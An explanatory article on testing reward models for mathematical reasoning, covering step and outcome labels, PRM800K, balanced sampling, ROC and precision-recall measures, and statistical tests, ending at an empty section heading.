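# Testing reward models by step accuracy and outcome accuracy on balanced samples

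## Reward models for reasoning and the labels they are tested against

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's output. In reasoning tasks, a language model writes a step-by-step solution to, say, a mathematics problem, and the reward model returns one or more numbers that estimate how likely the work is to be right. Developers use these scores to pick the best of n sampled solutions (called best-of-n) or to train a model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that score well. Both uses depend on accurate scores, so researchers test reward models on solutions whose correctness they already know.

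Step accuracy measures how well a reward model tells correct steps from incorrect ones, and outcome accuracy measures how well it tells solutions that reach the right answer from those that do not. These are different abilities, and what counts as "correct" in either test depends on where the labels came from.

### A solution with one wrong step

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, print a solution that a version of GPT-4 wrote to an easy problem. In a class of 30, 20 students scored 80 on a test, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100; what was the mean score? Shortened to five steps, the solution runs:

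1. The mean is the sum of all the scores divided by the number of students.
2. The sum is 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2.
3. That equals 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100.
4. 80 × 21 is 1680, so the total is 1680 + 720 + 100 = 2500.
5. 2500 divided by 30 is 83.33, so the answer is 83.33.

Step 3 is wrong because it replaces one score of 100 with 80, making the total 20 too low. The correct total is 2520, and the mean is 84.

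The generator is the model that wrote the solution. An evaluator is any model that scores steps or solutions, including a general language model prompted to judge them.

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a whole solution is correct, usually from final-answer labels. In an early comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) attached the final-answer label to every step of each training solution. All five steps of the solution above would therefore be labeled "incorrect", although steps 1 and 2 are sound. Such labels are more informative across many samples. The generator solved the class problem in 93.5% of its attempts, so an ORM that fits such data well should output about 0.94 after step 1, and less after step 3. Partway through a solution, the ORM's score is therefore an estimate of whether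 the final answer will be correct. The score after the last step rates the complete solution, and it is the only one Lightman and colleagues use.

A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict whether each reasoning step is correct. It outputs a score at the end of each step and has no separate output for the whole solution. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, write the difference between an ORM and a PRM as two functions. An ORM computes p = ORM(q, x), where q is the question and x is the solution, while a PRM computes pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ), where xₜ is step t of the solution. A good PRM should give high scores to steps 1 and 2 above and a low score to step 3.

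Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained a single model on both outcome and process data and called it an outcome and process reward model (OPRM). It scores each intermediate step, as a PRM does, and scores the whole solution at the final answer.

### Three kinds of label

The most direct label comes from a person who reads the step. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that is false or that must be undone to reach the right solution. The work is slow, and people disagree even about grade-school arithmetic. The team dropped annotators whose labels agreed poorly with others' and problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous, which removed about 20% of the data and left 1,560 solutions.

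A rollout label replaces the reader with a calculation. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used this method to build step-labelled training data without human annotators. A language model, the completer, receives the question and the first t steps and writes k different endings. The label is the share of endings that reach the right answer:

cₜ = (correct endings from step t) / (all endings from step t)

If two of three endings are right, cₜ is 0.67. A soft label uses that number directly, while a hard label converts it to yes or no, usually by calling the step correct if any ending succeeds. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight endings per step and varied the cut-off for calling a step correct from one success to seven. The PRMs they trained got worse as the cut-off rose.

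The final-answer label is the cheapest. A program compares the last line with a reference answer and ignores everything above it.

A person would call step 1 of the class problem correct, and its soft rollout label would nearly agree, at about 0.94, if the generator served as its own completer. The two labels differ more on harder problems. Lightman and colleagues also print a solution to a trigonometry problem, the simplification of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which the generator solved in only 0.1% of attempts. The opening line observes that 100° is not a special angle and that some identities will be needed. This is true but barely advances the solution. If the chance of success stays at 0.1%, all eight endings will fail about 99 times in 100, and the hard label for this correct step will be "incorrect". *SCAN* (2025) attributes such misjudgements mainly to the limits of the completer. *An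 Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) corrects for this by dividing the success rate after the step by the success rate from the question alone. In principle, that would give the trigonometry step a score of about 1, but with only eight endings both rates would usually be zero.

The opposite error, a positive label on a bad step, occurs when a completer corrects the mistake. Given steps 1 to 3 of the class solution, it might add up the scores again with the missing points included and reach 84. One such completion in eight is enough to give step 3 a positive hard label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) therefore sends steps to a language model and tells it to judge the step itself, even if later reasoning reaches the right answer, and to look for later corrections.

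A solution can also reach the right answer by chance, without correcting its error. Suppose step 4 had added 1680, 720 and 100 and mistakenly got 2520. The two mistakes would cancel, the answer would be 84, and the final-answer label would be "correct" despite two false lines in the solution. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) judges the answer and the reasoning separately, which allows four combinations: a right answer with or without an error in the reasoning, and a wrong answer with or without an error that the annotator can locate.

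Zhang and colleagues give one indication of how often rollouts and direct reading disagree, though the general rate is hard to know. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions by rollouts and by a large language model that read each step, then kept only the solutions where the two methods agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the total. The language model makes mistakes too, so rollout errors cannot explain all of the other 60%. Still, the gap fits the paper's distinction between a PRM, which should judge the step just taken, and a value model, which predicts success from that step on. Rollout labels measure the likelihood of later success, so a PRM trained on them and tested against human labels is tested on a slightly different quantity from the one it learned to predict.

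### Steps after the first error

Step 4 of the class solution is harder to label than step 3 because its arithmetic is correct for the expression carried over from earlier, but the total it gives for the students is wrong. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of defining a process reward among the drawbacks of PRMs, and the conventions for labeling such steps support this.

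Uesato and colleagues label each step by whether the steps so far are correct, so every step from the first major mistake onwards is incorrect, including steps 4 and 5. Zhang and colleagues instead delete all steps after the first incorrect one from their training data. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) cuts solutions at the same point, because a later step may be locally valid while its contribution to the answer is undefined.

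Cutting a solution off at its first error discards any later self-correction, which is common in models that reason at length. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) therefore labels later steps incorrect if they build on the mistake, and correct if they repair it or start a new, error-free approach. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test set for reasoning about sound recordings, is a little more lenient. A later step can count as correct if it only restates the situation without extending the wrong conclusion, but not if it uses the error as a premise. Under that rule, steps 4 and 5 of the class solution would both be incorrect.

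Annotators need a rule for identifying the first error in a solution. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* marks the earliest false assertion, even if the solution later corrects it or a different, later mistake led to the wrong answer. Annotators following the "major mistake" rule of Uesato and colleagues might sometimes choose a different step.

### PRM800K

The most important human step labels for the comparisons in later sections come from PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released with their paper. Sun and colleagues use it for training and as the source of a step-level test. PRM800K contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, all from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The OpenAI team moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into its training data and kept the remaining 500, which later papers call MATH500, for evaluation.

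A single GPT-4 base model generated all the solutions. The team had fine-tuned it on correct solutions it had generated earlier, so that it would put each step on a new line. The annotators knew the correct final answer but did not see a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one approach.

Each step is labelled positive, neutral or negative (+1, 0 or −1). The paper describes neutral steps in two ways. The main text calls them ambiguous, for example because they are subtly misleading or are poor suggestions that are technically valid. The stricter labelling instructions require a neutral step to be correct, reasonable and easy to verify, so that it differs from a positive step only in not advancing the solution. Neutral steps are correct under this second definition, and they are usually counted as positive. How they were counted made little difference to the PRM in the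 original paper. When it picked the best of 1,860 samples per problem, it solved 78.2% of the test problems with neutral steps counted as positive and 77.4% with them counted as negative.

Two collection decisions shaped the dataset more than the treatment of neutral steps did. In the second phase, which supplied about 95% of the labels, the team mostly showed annotators solutions that its best PRM at the time rated highly despite a wrong final answer. Annotators also stopped at the first negative step, so later steps have no labels. For the class solution, PRM800K would have labels for steps 1 to 3 but not for steps 4 and 5.

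Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer, although the paper counts 73.1% of the labelled steps as correct. It doesn't say whether that figure includes neutral steps, but most of the remaining 26.9% must be neutral. The dataset has between ten and eleven labels per solution, and a second-phase solution can have at most one −1, so negative labels can make up only about a tenth of the total. If neutral steps, labelled 0, count as positive, nearly nine in ten labelled steps are positive.

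### Step accuracy and outcome accuracy

An evaluator scores each step or solution, and its verdict is "correct" if the score is above a threshold and "incorrect" if it is below. Step accuracy is the share of steps whose verdict matches the step label. Outcome accuracy is the share of complete solutions whose verdict matches the final-answer label.

Suppose a PRM gives the five steps of the class solution the scores 0.98, 0.96, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.60, and the threshold is 0.5. It accepts every step except step 3. Under the PRM800K convention, only the first three steps have labels, so its step accuracy is 100%. Uesato and colleagues count steps 4 and 5 as incorrect, which lowers the step accuracy to 60%.

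Outcome accuracy needs one score per solution. An ORM supplies it directly. A PRM needs an aggregation rule that combines its step scores, and the rule can decide the verdict:

| Aggregation rule | Solution score | On the example | Verdict at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | lowest of p₁, …, pₙ | 0.10 | incorrect |
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.04 | incorrect |
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.67 | correct |
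| Last score | pₙ | 0.60 | correct |

Lightman and colleagues score a solution by the product of its step scores, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. The product slightly penalizes long solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, and twenty multiply to 0.36, which is below a threshold of 0.5 although no single step looks doubtful. The minimum step score avoids this, and in their best-of-1,860 test it came within a percentage point of the product. With the mean, many high step scores can offset a low one.

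Sun and colleagues found that the last step's score worked poorly for PRMs trained on human labels, but much better for OPRMs and for PRMs trained on rollout labels. Zhang and colleagues found the same split between human and rollout labels. They explain that a PRM trained on rollout labels estimates at each step the chance that the final answer will be right. Multiplying these overlapping estimates counts the same risk repeatedly, while the last estimate already takes the whole solution into account. However, both groups were choosing among sampled solutions, which requires only that better solutions score higher. Outcome accuracy also requires the scores to fall on the correct side of a threshold, so the best rule for selection need not be the best rule here.

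The reverse conversion is simpler. To measure an ORM's step accuracy, a tester reads its score at the end of each step and applies a threshold, even though the score predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

Neither step accuracy nor outcome accuracy means much without the base rate, the share of positive cases in the test set. Most steps in PRM800K are correct, so an evaluator that accepts every step has high step accuracy even though it finds no errors. Most of its full solutions are wrong, so an evaluator that rejects every solution has high outcome accuracy. Fresh samples from the generator do not solve the problem, because the base rate then varies by question. Nearly all samples are right on the class problem and wrong on the trigonometry problem, so an evaluator could judge almost all of them correctly by recognising which problem is hard, without reading the solutions.

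## What balancing changes and what a ROC curve measures

At a given threshold, two rates describe an evaluator's verdicts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct cases it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect cases it rejects. If π is the base rate, then

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR

Accuracy is therefore a weighted average of TPR and TNR, and the weights are the shares of positives and negatives in the test set. On a balanced test set both weights are one half, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy, (TPR + TNR) / 2.

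Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of correct cases and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, whatever share of the cases is correct. The table shows its results at three base rates, including 14.2%, the share of correct solutions in PRM800K.

| Base rate | 50% | 90% | 14.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 88% | 73% |
| Accuracy of the better constant verdict | 50% | 90% | 86% |
| Share of acceptances that are right | 75% | 96% | 33% |
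| Share of rejections that are right | 87.5% | 44% | 98% |

At a base rate of 90%, the evaluator's accuracy is eight points higher than on the balanced set, yet accepting everything would do better. Its error flags are also less reliable. Among 1,000 cases it rejects 70 of the 100 incorrect ones and 90 of the 900 correct ones, so only 70 of its 160 rejections point to a real error. The general formulas are:

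share of acceptances that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − TNR))

share of rejections that are right = (1 − π) × TNR / ((1 − π) × TNR + π × (1 − TPR))

Statisticians call the share of acceptances that are right the precision.

Balanced accuracy can hide a very low rate behind a high one. An evaluator that accepts everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of zero, which average to 50%, the same as a coin toss. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, a test set of olympiad mathematics solutions with human step labels, therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two rates, which they call Balanced F1:

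harmonic mean = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

For rates of 90% and 70%, the harmonic mean is 78.75%, only slightly below the ordinary mean of 80%. The gap between the two means is (TPR − TNR)² / (2 × (TPR + TNR)), so it grows quickly as the rates move apart. When GPT-4.1 judged single steps in Hard2Verify, its balanced accuracy was 56.17% and its harmonic mean was 24.66%, which implies rates of about 98% and 14%. Pandit and colleagues found that weak evaluators marked nearly every step as correct, so the 14% is almost certainly the TNR. Because 58% of the steps are correct, GPT-4.1's plain accuracy would be about 63%, even though it missed about six of every seven errors.

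A low harmonic mean can come from a badly placed threshold as well as from poor judgement. An evaluator that accepts 90% of cases at random has a harmonic mean of 18%, while a coin toss has 50%, although neither uses any information about correctness.

### A ROC curve from eight cases

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve covers every threshold, so there is no need to choose one. It plots the TPR against the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of incorrect cases accepted, or 1 − TNR. Suppose an evaluator scores four correct and four incorrect solutions. The table lists them from the highest score to the lowest, with the TPR and FPR that result from accepting every solution down to each row.

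| Score | Label | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | correct | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.90 | correct | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.80 | incorrect | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | correct | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | incorrect | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | correct | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | incorrect | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | incorrect | 1 | 1 |

The curve starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is above every score and the evaluator accepts nothing. Lowering the threshold past a correct case moves the curve up by 0.25, and lowering it past an incorrect case moves it right by 0.25. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.8125, the total area of four rectangles that are each 0.25 wide and have heights of 0.50, 0.75, 1 and 1.

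Counting pairs gives the same number. Four correct and four incorrect cases make 16 pairs, and the correct case has the higher score in 13 of them, or 0.8125. In radiology, Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the AUC as the probability that a random diseased patient receives a more suspicious rating than a random healthy one. They also identified it with the Wilcoxon statistic, an older measure of whether one group tends to rank above another. For a reward model, with s⁺ the score of a random correct case and s⁻ that of a random incorrect one,

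AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ × P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Scores without any information give 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The second term covers ties. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) describes three ways to draw a group of tied cases: all the correct ones first, all the incorrect ones first, or a straight line between the two ends. Only the straight line matches the half credit in the formula. Ties are common when the evaluator is a language model that answers just "correct" or "incorrect". Such a judge has a single ROC point, and the area under the straight lines from that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) is (TPR + TNR) / 2, its balanced accuracy. Comparing that figure with a PRM's AUC is not quite fair, because the PRM's curve has many thresholds and the judge has one.

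### Ranking and thresholds

With a threshold of 0.5, the evaluator in the table accepts five of the eight solutions. Its TPR is 75% and its TNR is 50%, so its balanced accuracy is 62.5%. A threshold of 0.35, 0.65 or 0.85 would raise the balanced accuracy to 75%. The AUC is 0.81 at every threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores.

The rule that combines step scores can make this gap much wider. Suppose a PRM gives every step of a correct fifteen-step solution a score of 0.95. The product is 0.46, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects the solution. If incorrect solutions of the same length have one step with a score of 0.20 and the rest at 0.95, their product is about 0.10. The PRM then ranks every correct solution above every incorrect one, so its AUC is 1. But its balanced accuracy is only 50% at a threshold of 0.5, because it rejects everything, and would be 100% at a threshold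 of 0.3.

Taking the fifteenth root of each product would leave balanced accuracy at 50% with a threshold of 0.5. The correct solutions would score 0.95 and the incorrect ones about 0.86, so the evaluator would accept them all. The ROC curve would not change either, because all the solutions have the same number of steps. If lengths differ, taking the root that matches each solution's length changes the order of the solutions, and therefore the AUC.

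Hard2Verify turns PRM step scores into verdicts with a fixed threshold, so a poor result may reflect weak ranking or a threshold that does not suit the model. Also reporting the AUC would help distinguish the two.

A tester who wants to tune the threshold should do so on separate cases, because choosing the best threshold on the test set overstates accuracy. One option is to cap false acceptances directly. Wu, Han and Yuan (2026), in *VAE-Inf*, use a method of this kind for imbalanced classification in general. Applied to reasoning, it takes n incorrect solutions from outside the test set, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and uses score number

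k = ⌈(1 − δ) × (n + 1)⌉

as the threshold, where δ is the highest acceptable FPR and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 incorrect solutions and δ = 5%, the threshold is the 190th score. On average the evaluator will then accept at most 5% of new incorrect solutions, provided that they resemble the old ones. A new generator or a harder set of problems would break that condition.

### Random and selective subsampling

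Testers usually balance a set by discarding cases from the larger class. If they discard at random, the expected ROC curve stays the same. The TPR depends only on correct cases, and a random half of them should contain about the same share above any threshold as the whole. The same applies to the FPR and the incorrect cases. Precision does change, because it mixes the two classes. With r incorrect cases for every correct one,

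precision = TPR / (TPR + r × FPR)

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) checked this by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They generated datasets of 10,000 cases with one, nine or 99 negatives per positive, keeping each class's score distribution fixed. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median AUC was the same at all three ratios. But at one point on the ROC curve, precision fell from 0.87 with nine negatives per positive to 0.39 with 99.

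Randomly discarding cases has little benefit if the aim is only to remove the effect of the base rate on the result. A tester with 900 correct and 100 incorrect cases can compute the TPR and TNR on all of them and average the two to get balanced accuracy. For the evaluator with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.70, the standard error of that average is 2.3 points, compared with 2.7 points if the tester keeps only 100 of the correct cases.

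The better reason to build a balanced set is to control which problems the solutions come from. For example, a tester might sample 100 solutions to each of two problems, with 90 correct for the easy problem and 10 for the hard one. The full set is balanced, with 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions. An evaluator that gives every solution to the easy problem 0.9 and every solution to the hard one 0.1 has an accuracy of 90% and an AUC of 0.90. If the tester keeps ten correct and ten incorrect solutions for each problem, accuracy falls to 50% and the AUC to 0.50.

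Balancing within each question is selective subsampling, so it changes the ROC curve, in this case for a good reason. It also narrows the test to problems of middling difficulty for the generator, because a problem that the generator always or never solves can't be balanced and is left out. The trigonometry problem from PRM800K, which the generator solved once in a thousand attempts, would need about a thousand samples to supply one correct solution.

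Other kinds of selection change the curve too:

- **Difficulty of the error.** Suppose half the incorrect solutions contain an obvious slip and half a subtle one, and the evaluator rejects 95% and 45% of them respectively. Its TNR is 70%. A test set that keeps only the subtle errors lowers the TNR to 45% and, with a TPR of 90%, balanced accuracy from 80% to 67.5%.
- **Length.** If incorrect solutions tend to be long, the product rule will rank them low even when the step scores carry no information. Matching correct and incorrect solutions by length removes this advantage.
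- **Position.** PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so a negative step is always the last labelled step of its solution. An evaluator that simply trusts early steps more than late ones would therefore do better than chance on a random balanced sample of steps.

A published AUC is thus hard to interpret without the rule that selected the cases.

### Curves that cross

Two evaluators can have the same AUC and behave very differently. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two, labeled A and B in the table, that both have an AUC of 0.8. A's positive scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while its negative scores cluster near 0. B's negative scores are spread evenly over the same range, while its positive scores cluster near 1. The other figures in the table follow from these distributions.

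| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 32% | 4% |
| TPR at an FPR of 10% | 56% | 34% |
| TPR at an FPR of 50% | 84% | 94% |
| FPR at a TPR of 95% | 81% | 53% |

The curves cross at an FPR of about 28%. A is better to the left of that point, where the evaluator accepts few incorrect solutions, and B is better to the right.

The left side of the curve matters most for best-of-n selection, which keeps only the highest-scoring solution. Suppose a problem has eleven sampled solutions, one correct and ten incorrect, with scores drawn independently from these distributions. The correct solution has the highest score about 50% of the time with A and 29% of the time with B. But B is better for discarding incorrect solutions while keeping 95% of the correct ones.

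Richardson and colleagues compare crossing curves by computing a partial AUC, the area up to a chosen FPR. They used a limit of 0.1 and rescaled the area so that random scores still give 0.5. This separated two simulated classifiers that the full AUC could not distinguish, and the result did not vary with the base rate. However, the partial area depends on few cases. In a balanced set of 1,000 solutions, an FPR of 1% corresponds to five of the 500 incorrect solutions.

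The FPR at 95% TPR describes the opposite end of the curve, and its meaning depends on which class a paper calls positive. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, which trains a classifier on traces of a model's internal computation, treats incorrect steps as positive and reports an FPR of 37.09% at 95% TPR on arithmetic problems. With correct steps as positive, the classifier accepts 62.91% of correct steps at a TNR of 95%. This is a demanding test of error detection, and it uses a different point on the curve from the FPR at 95% TPR in the table above. The AUC needs no such conversion because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

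### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the TPR, over all thresholds. For random scores, the area under the curve equals the share of positive cases, so the same area can be good on one test set and poor on another.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, used the entropy of a language model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, to predict whether its answers on a reading-comprehension test called Belebele were right. The AUC was 55%, close to chance. The precision-recall area was 91% with correct answers as the positive class and 12% with errors as the positive class, about what random scores would give if nine in ten answers were correct. A classifier with a low precision-recall area can also do better than chance. On Boolean logic problems, where only 0.2% of steps were incorrect, the computational-graph classifier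 had an AUC of 75.87% and a precision-recall area of 0.97% for errors, nearly five times the chance level.

Saito and Rehmsmeier nevertheless prefer precision-recall curves for imbalanced data. At one point on B's ROC curve in their simulation, B accepts 500 of 1,000 positives. With 1,000 negatives, B also accepts 160 negatives, so its precision, the share of its acceptances that are right, is about 75%. With 10,000 negatives, it accepts 1,600, and precision falls to about 25%. The ROC curve is the same in both cases, so they argue that readers will misjudge how reliable the acceptances are.

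They also tested five programs that search for microRNA genes, on a set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro ranked first by area under the ROC curve, with 0.886, but its area under the precision-recall curve was just 0.054. MiRFinder ranked first by precision-recall area, with 0.106, although its ROC area was only 0.772.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule that imbalance calls for the precision-recall area. They rewrite both areas as averages over thresholds t, where each t is the score of a random positive case:

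AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases scoring above t]

The divisor in the second formula is small when t is high, so the formula gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking. The choice between the measures for comparing two models on one test set therefore depends on which mistakes matter most, and imbalance does not determine that.

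The eight scored solutions show the effect. Two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order: the incorrect solution at 0.80 is above the correct one at 0.70, and the incorrect one at 0.60 is above the correct one at 0.40. Swapping either pair raises the AUC from 0.8125 to 0.875. Average precision, a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, rises from 0.854 to 0.917 after the upper swap but only to 0.888 after the lower one.

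McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC when it is unknown how the model will be used or when missing a positive has serious consequences. They recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when false positives have serious consequences and only the top candidates go forward, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. Best-of-n selection resembles the second case, although a partial AUC also concentrates on the top of the ranking and does not depend on the base rate.

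They also prove, under restrictive assumptions, that the precision-recall area favours improvements in groups with a higher share of positives. If this carries over to reasoning tests, a precision-recall area pooled over unbalanced problems would give more weight to easy problems, which have more correct solutions. Balancing within each problem removes this difference in the share of correct solutions.

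The disagreement has continued. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that repeated the general rule, 167 of them without a citation. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still warns that the AUC can be misleading under severe imbalance. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) has a narrower objection: its task requires limiting the proportion of false positives among all detections, and a low FPR does not guarantee that.

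This objection is sound, but a precision-recall curve drawn on a balanced test set would not meet it either, because it gives precision at a base rate of 50%, which few users will encounter. For balanced sets, it makes more sense to compare evaluators by ROC curve, then pick a point on the curve and calculate precision at the base rate expected in use. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, also balances its cases and uses the AUC as its main measure, with the precision-recall area as a secondary one.

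### Standard errors and paired tests

An accuracy of p on n independent cases has a standard error of √(p × (1 − p) / n) (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). For an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 cases, the standard error is about 1.3 points and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 77.5% to 82.5%.

Steps from one solution are not independent, because an evaluator that misunderstands the problem will probably misjudge several of them. Suppose the 1,000 cases are ten steps from each of 100 solutions, and the evaluator's successes on any two steps of a solution have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as it would be if the steps were independent, and the standard error rises from 1.3 to 2.4 points. Miller found an even larger effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions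 as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages.

Solutions to the same problem are also related, so it is safest to resample whole problems. The tester draws problems at random with replacement, keeps all of each drawn problem's solutions and steps, and recomputes the result. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. This bootstrap works for step accuracy, balanced accuracy and the AUC. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason, and cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

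On a set with balanced questions, grouping solutions by problem can also make the interval narrower. An evaluator that is too lenient on one problem is more accurate on that problem's correct solutions and less accurate on its incorrect ones, and these effects partly cancel in balanced accuracy. Resampling whole problems accounts for this too.

When two evaluators judge the same cases, the tester should compare them case by case. Say A is right on 80% of 1,000 cases and B on 77%. Treating the results as separate samples gives a difference of 3 points with a standard error of 1.8, which could easily be chance. McNemar's test uses only the cases where exactly one evaluator is right. If A alone is right on 80 cases and B alone on 50, the test statistic, with the usual correction for small counts, is

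(|80 − 50| − 1)² / (80 + 50) = 6.5

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, which is much stronger evidence that A is better. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for such comparisons, switches to an exact calculation when the two models' results differ on fewer than 25 cases.

DeLong's test does the same for two AUCs. For each correct case, it finds the share of incorrect cases with lower scores, and for each incorrect case, the share of correct cases with higher scores. The spread of these shares gives the standard error of each AUC. Combining these errors with the covariance of the shares between evaluators gives the standard error of the difference. For the eight scored solutions, the AUC of 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.17, so even this AUC is compatible with random scores.

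Both tests assume the cases are independent. If the set has several steps or solutions per problem, the tester can resample problems as before and compute the difference between the evaluators for each resample.

Comparisons with many pairs need a further correction, because some gaps will appear significant by chance. Hard2Verify compares 29 evaluators, which makes 406 possible pairs. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores for nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Only overall scores were public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which might have shown some of those three gaps to be significant.

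## Controlled experiments: one base model trained on step labels, answer labels or both

Released reward models usually differ in size, base model and training recipe, so a performance gap between two of them is weak evidence about the effect of their labels. A controlled experiment starts every reward model from the same base model and changes only the labels. Sun and colleagues attempted this in an appendix, where they tested an ORM, a PRM and an OPRM on a balanced set of steps and a balanced set of whole solutions.

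### Two balanced tests of Llemma-7B

Sun and colleagues used Llemma-7B, an open language model for mathematics with about 7 billion parameters, as the base model and added an output layer that returns a single score. They trained each evaluator for two passes through its data, using the same learning rate and batch size for all of them.

For the step test, they randomly sampled equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps from the test portion of PRM800K. For the outcome test, they used their own 7B generator to write solutions to MATH500 problems, checked the final answers, and selected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

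| Evaluator | Step accuracy | Outcome accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ORM | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| PRM | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| OPRM | 79.8% | 74.4% |

The first two rows of the published table both have the ORM's name. The second row must be the PRM, because according to the accompanying text, the PRM distinguishes steps much better than the ORM.

Sun and colleagues also plot ROC curves for both tests but do not report the AUCs. The PRM and the OPRM discriminate better than the ORM on steps, and the OPRM discriminates better than the other two on outcomes.

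The table is consistent with two explanations. The more natural one is that step labels teach a model to judge steps, answer labels teach it to judge outcomes, and a mixture teaches both. The other is that each evaluator does best on cases that resemble its training data.

### Labels and training solutions changed together

The PRM was trained on PRM800K's GPT-4 solutions and human labels, and the step test comes from the same source. The ORM was trained on solutions that Sun and colleagues sampled from their own language model, 32 per question, and labelled by final answer. The outcome test uses the same kind of solutions and labels. The OPRM was trained on both sources, so both tests resembled its training data.

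The two sources contain different mistakes. PRM800K's annotators mostly labelled wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly, so the errors tend to be convincing. The mistakes in the ORM's training data are the ordinary ones of a 7B generator that solves only about a fifth of MATH500 problems when it always picks the likeliest next word. The ORM's step accuracy of 64.3% might be due as much to unfamiliar, subtler errors as to a lack of step labels. Differences in writing style probably matter less, because Sun and colleagues had trained the generator on correct steps from PRM800K.

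The amount of training data also differs. Their training split has 11,500 questions, so sampling 32 solutions per question would give the ORM up to 368,000 solutions, compared with about 75,000 in PRM800K. They also kept the ratio of right to wrong solutions for each question between 1:3 and 3:1. If they did this by discarding solutions, a question with 4 right solutions out of 32 would keep at most 12 wrong ones, and a question with no right solutions would be dropped. They do not report how many solutions remained, or whether these three evaluators trained on all five difficulty levels of MATH or only the easiest three, as in the paper's main experiments. Each PRM800K solution also has about ten labels, so it is unclear whether to count solutions or labels, though the OPRM had the most data by either count.

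The position of the errors is another difference, because PRM800K's labels stop at the first one. How much this helps an evaluator depends on where errors fall. If every step reached without an earlier error had the same chance of being wrong, correct and incorrect steps would have the same spread of positions, and the step number would not help predict whether a step is correct.

Suppose instead that each solution's first error is equally likely to fall on any of its first 20 steps. Annotators would then label 10.5 steps per solution on average, close to the real figure. A rule that accepts steps 1 to 10 and rejects all later ones would accept 76% of correct steps and reject 50% of incorrect ones. Its accuracy on a balanced sample would be 63%, about a point below the ORM's, even though it uses only the step's position.

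The PRM and the OPRM could have learned such a rule from PRM800K, but the ORM's training did not encourage it, because every token of a solution had the same label. Some of the 16-point gap on steps may therefore come from position.

### Sample sizes, thresholds and aggregation

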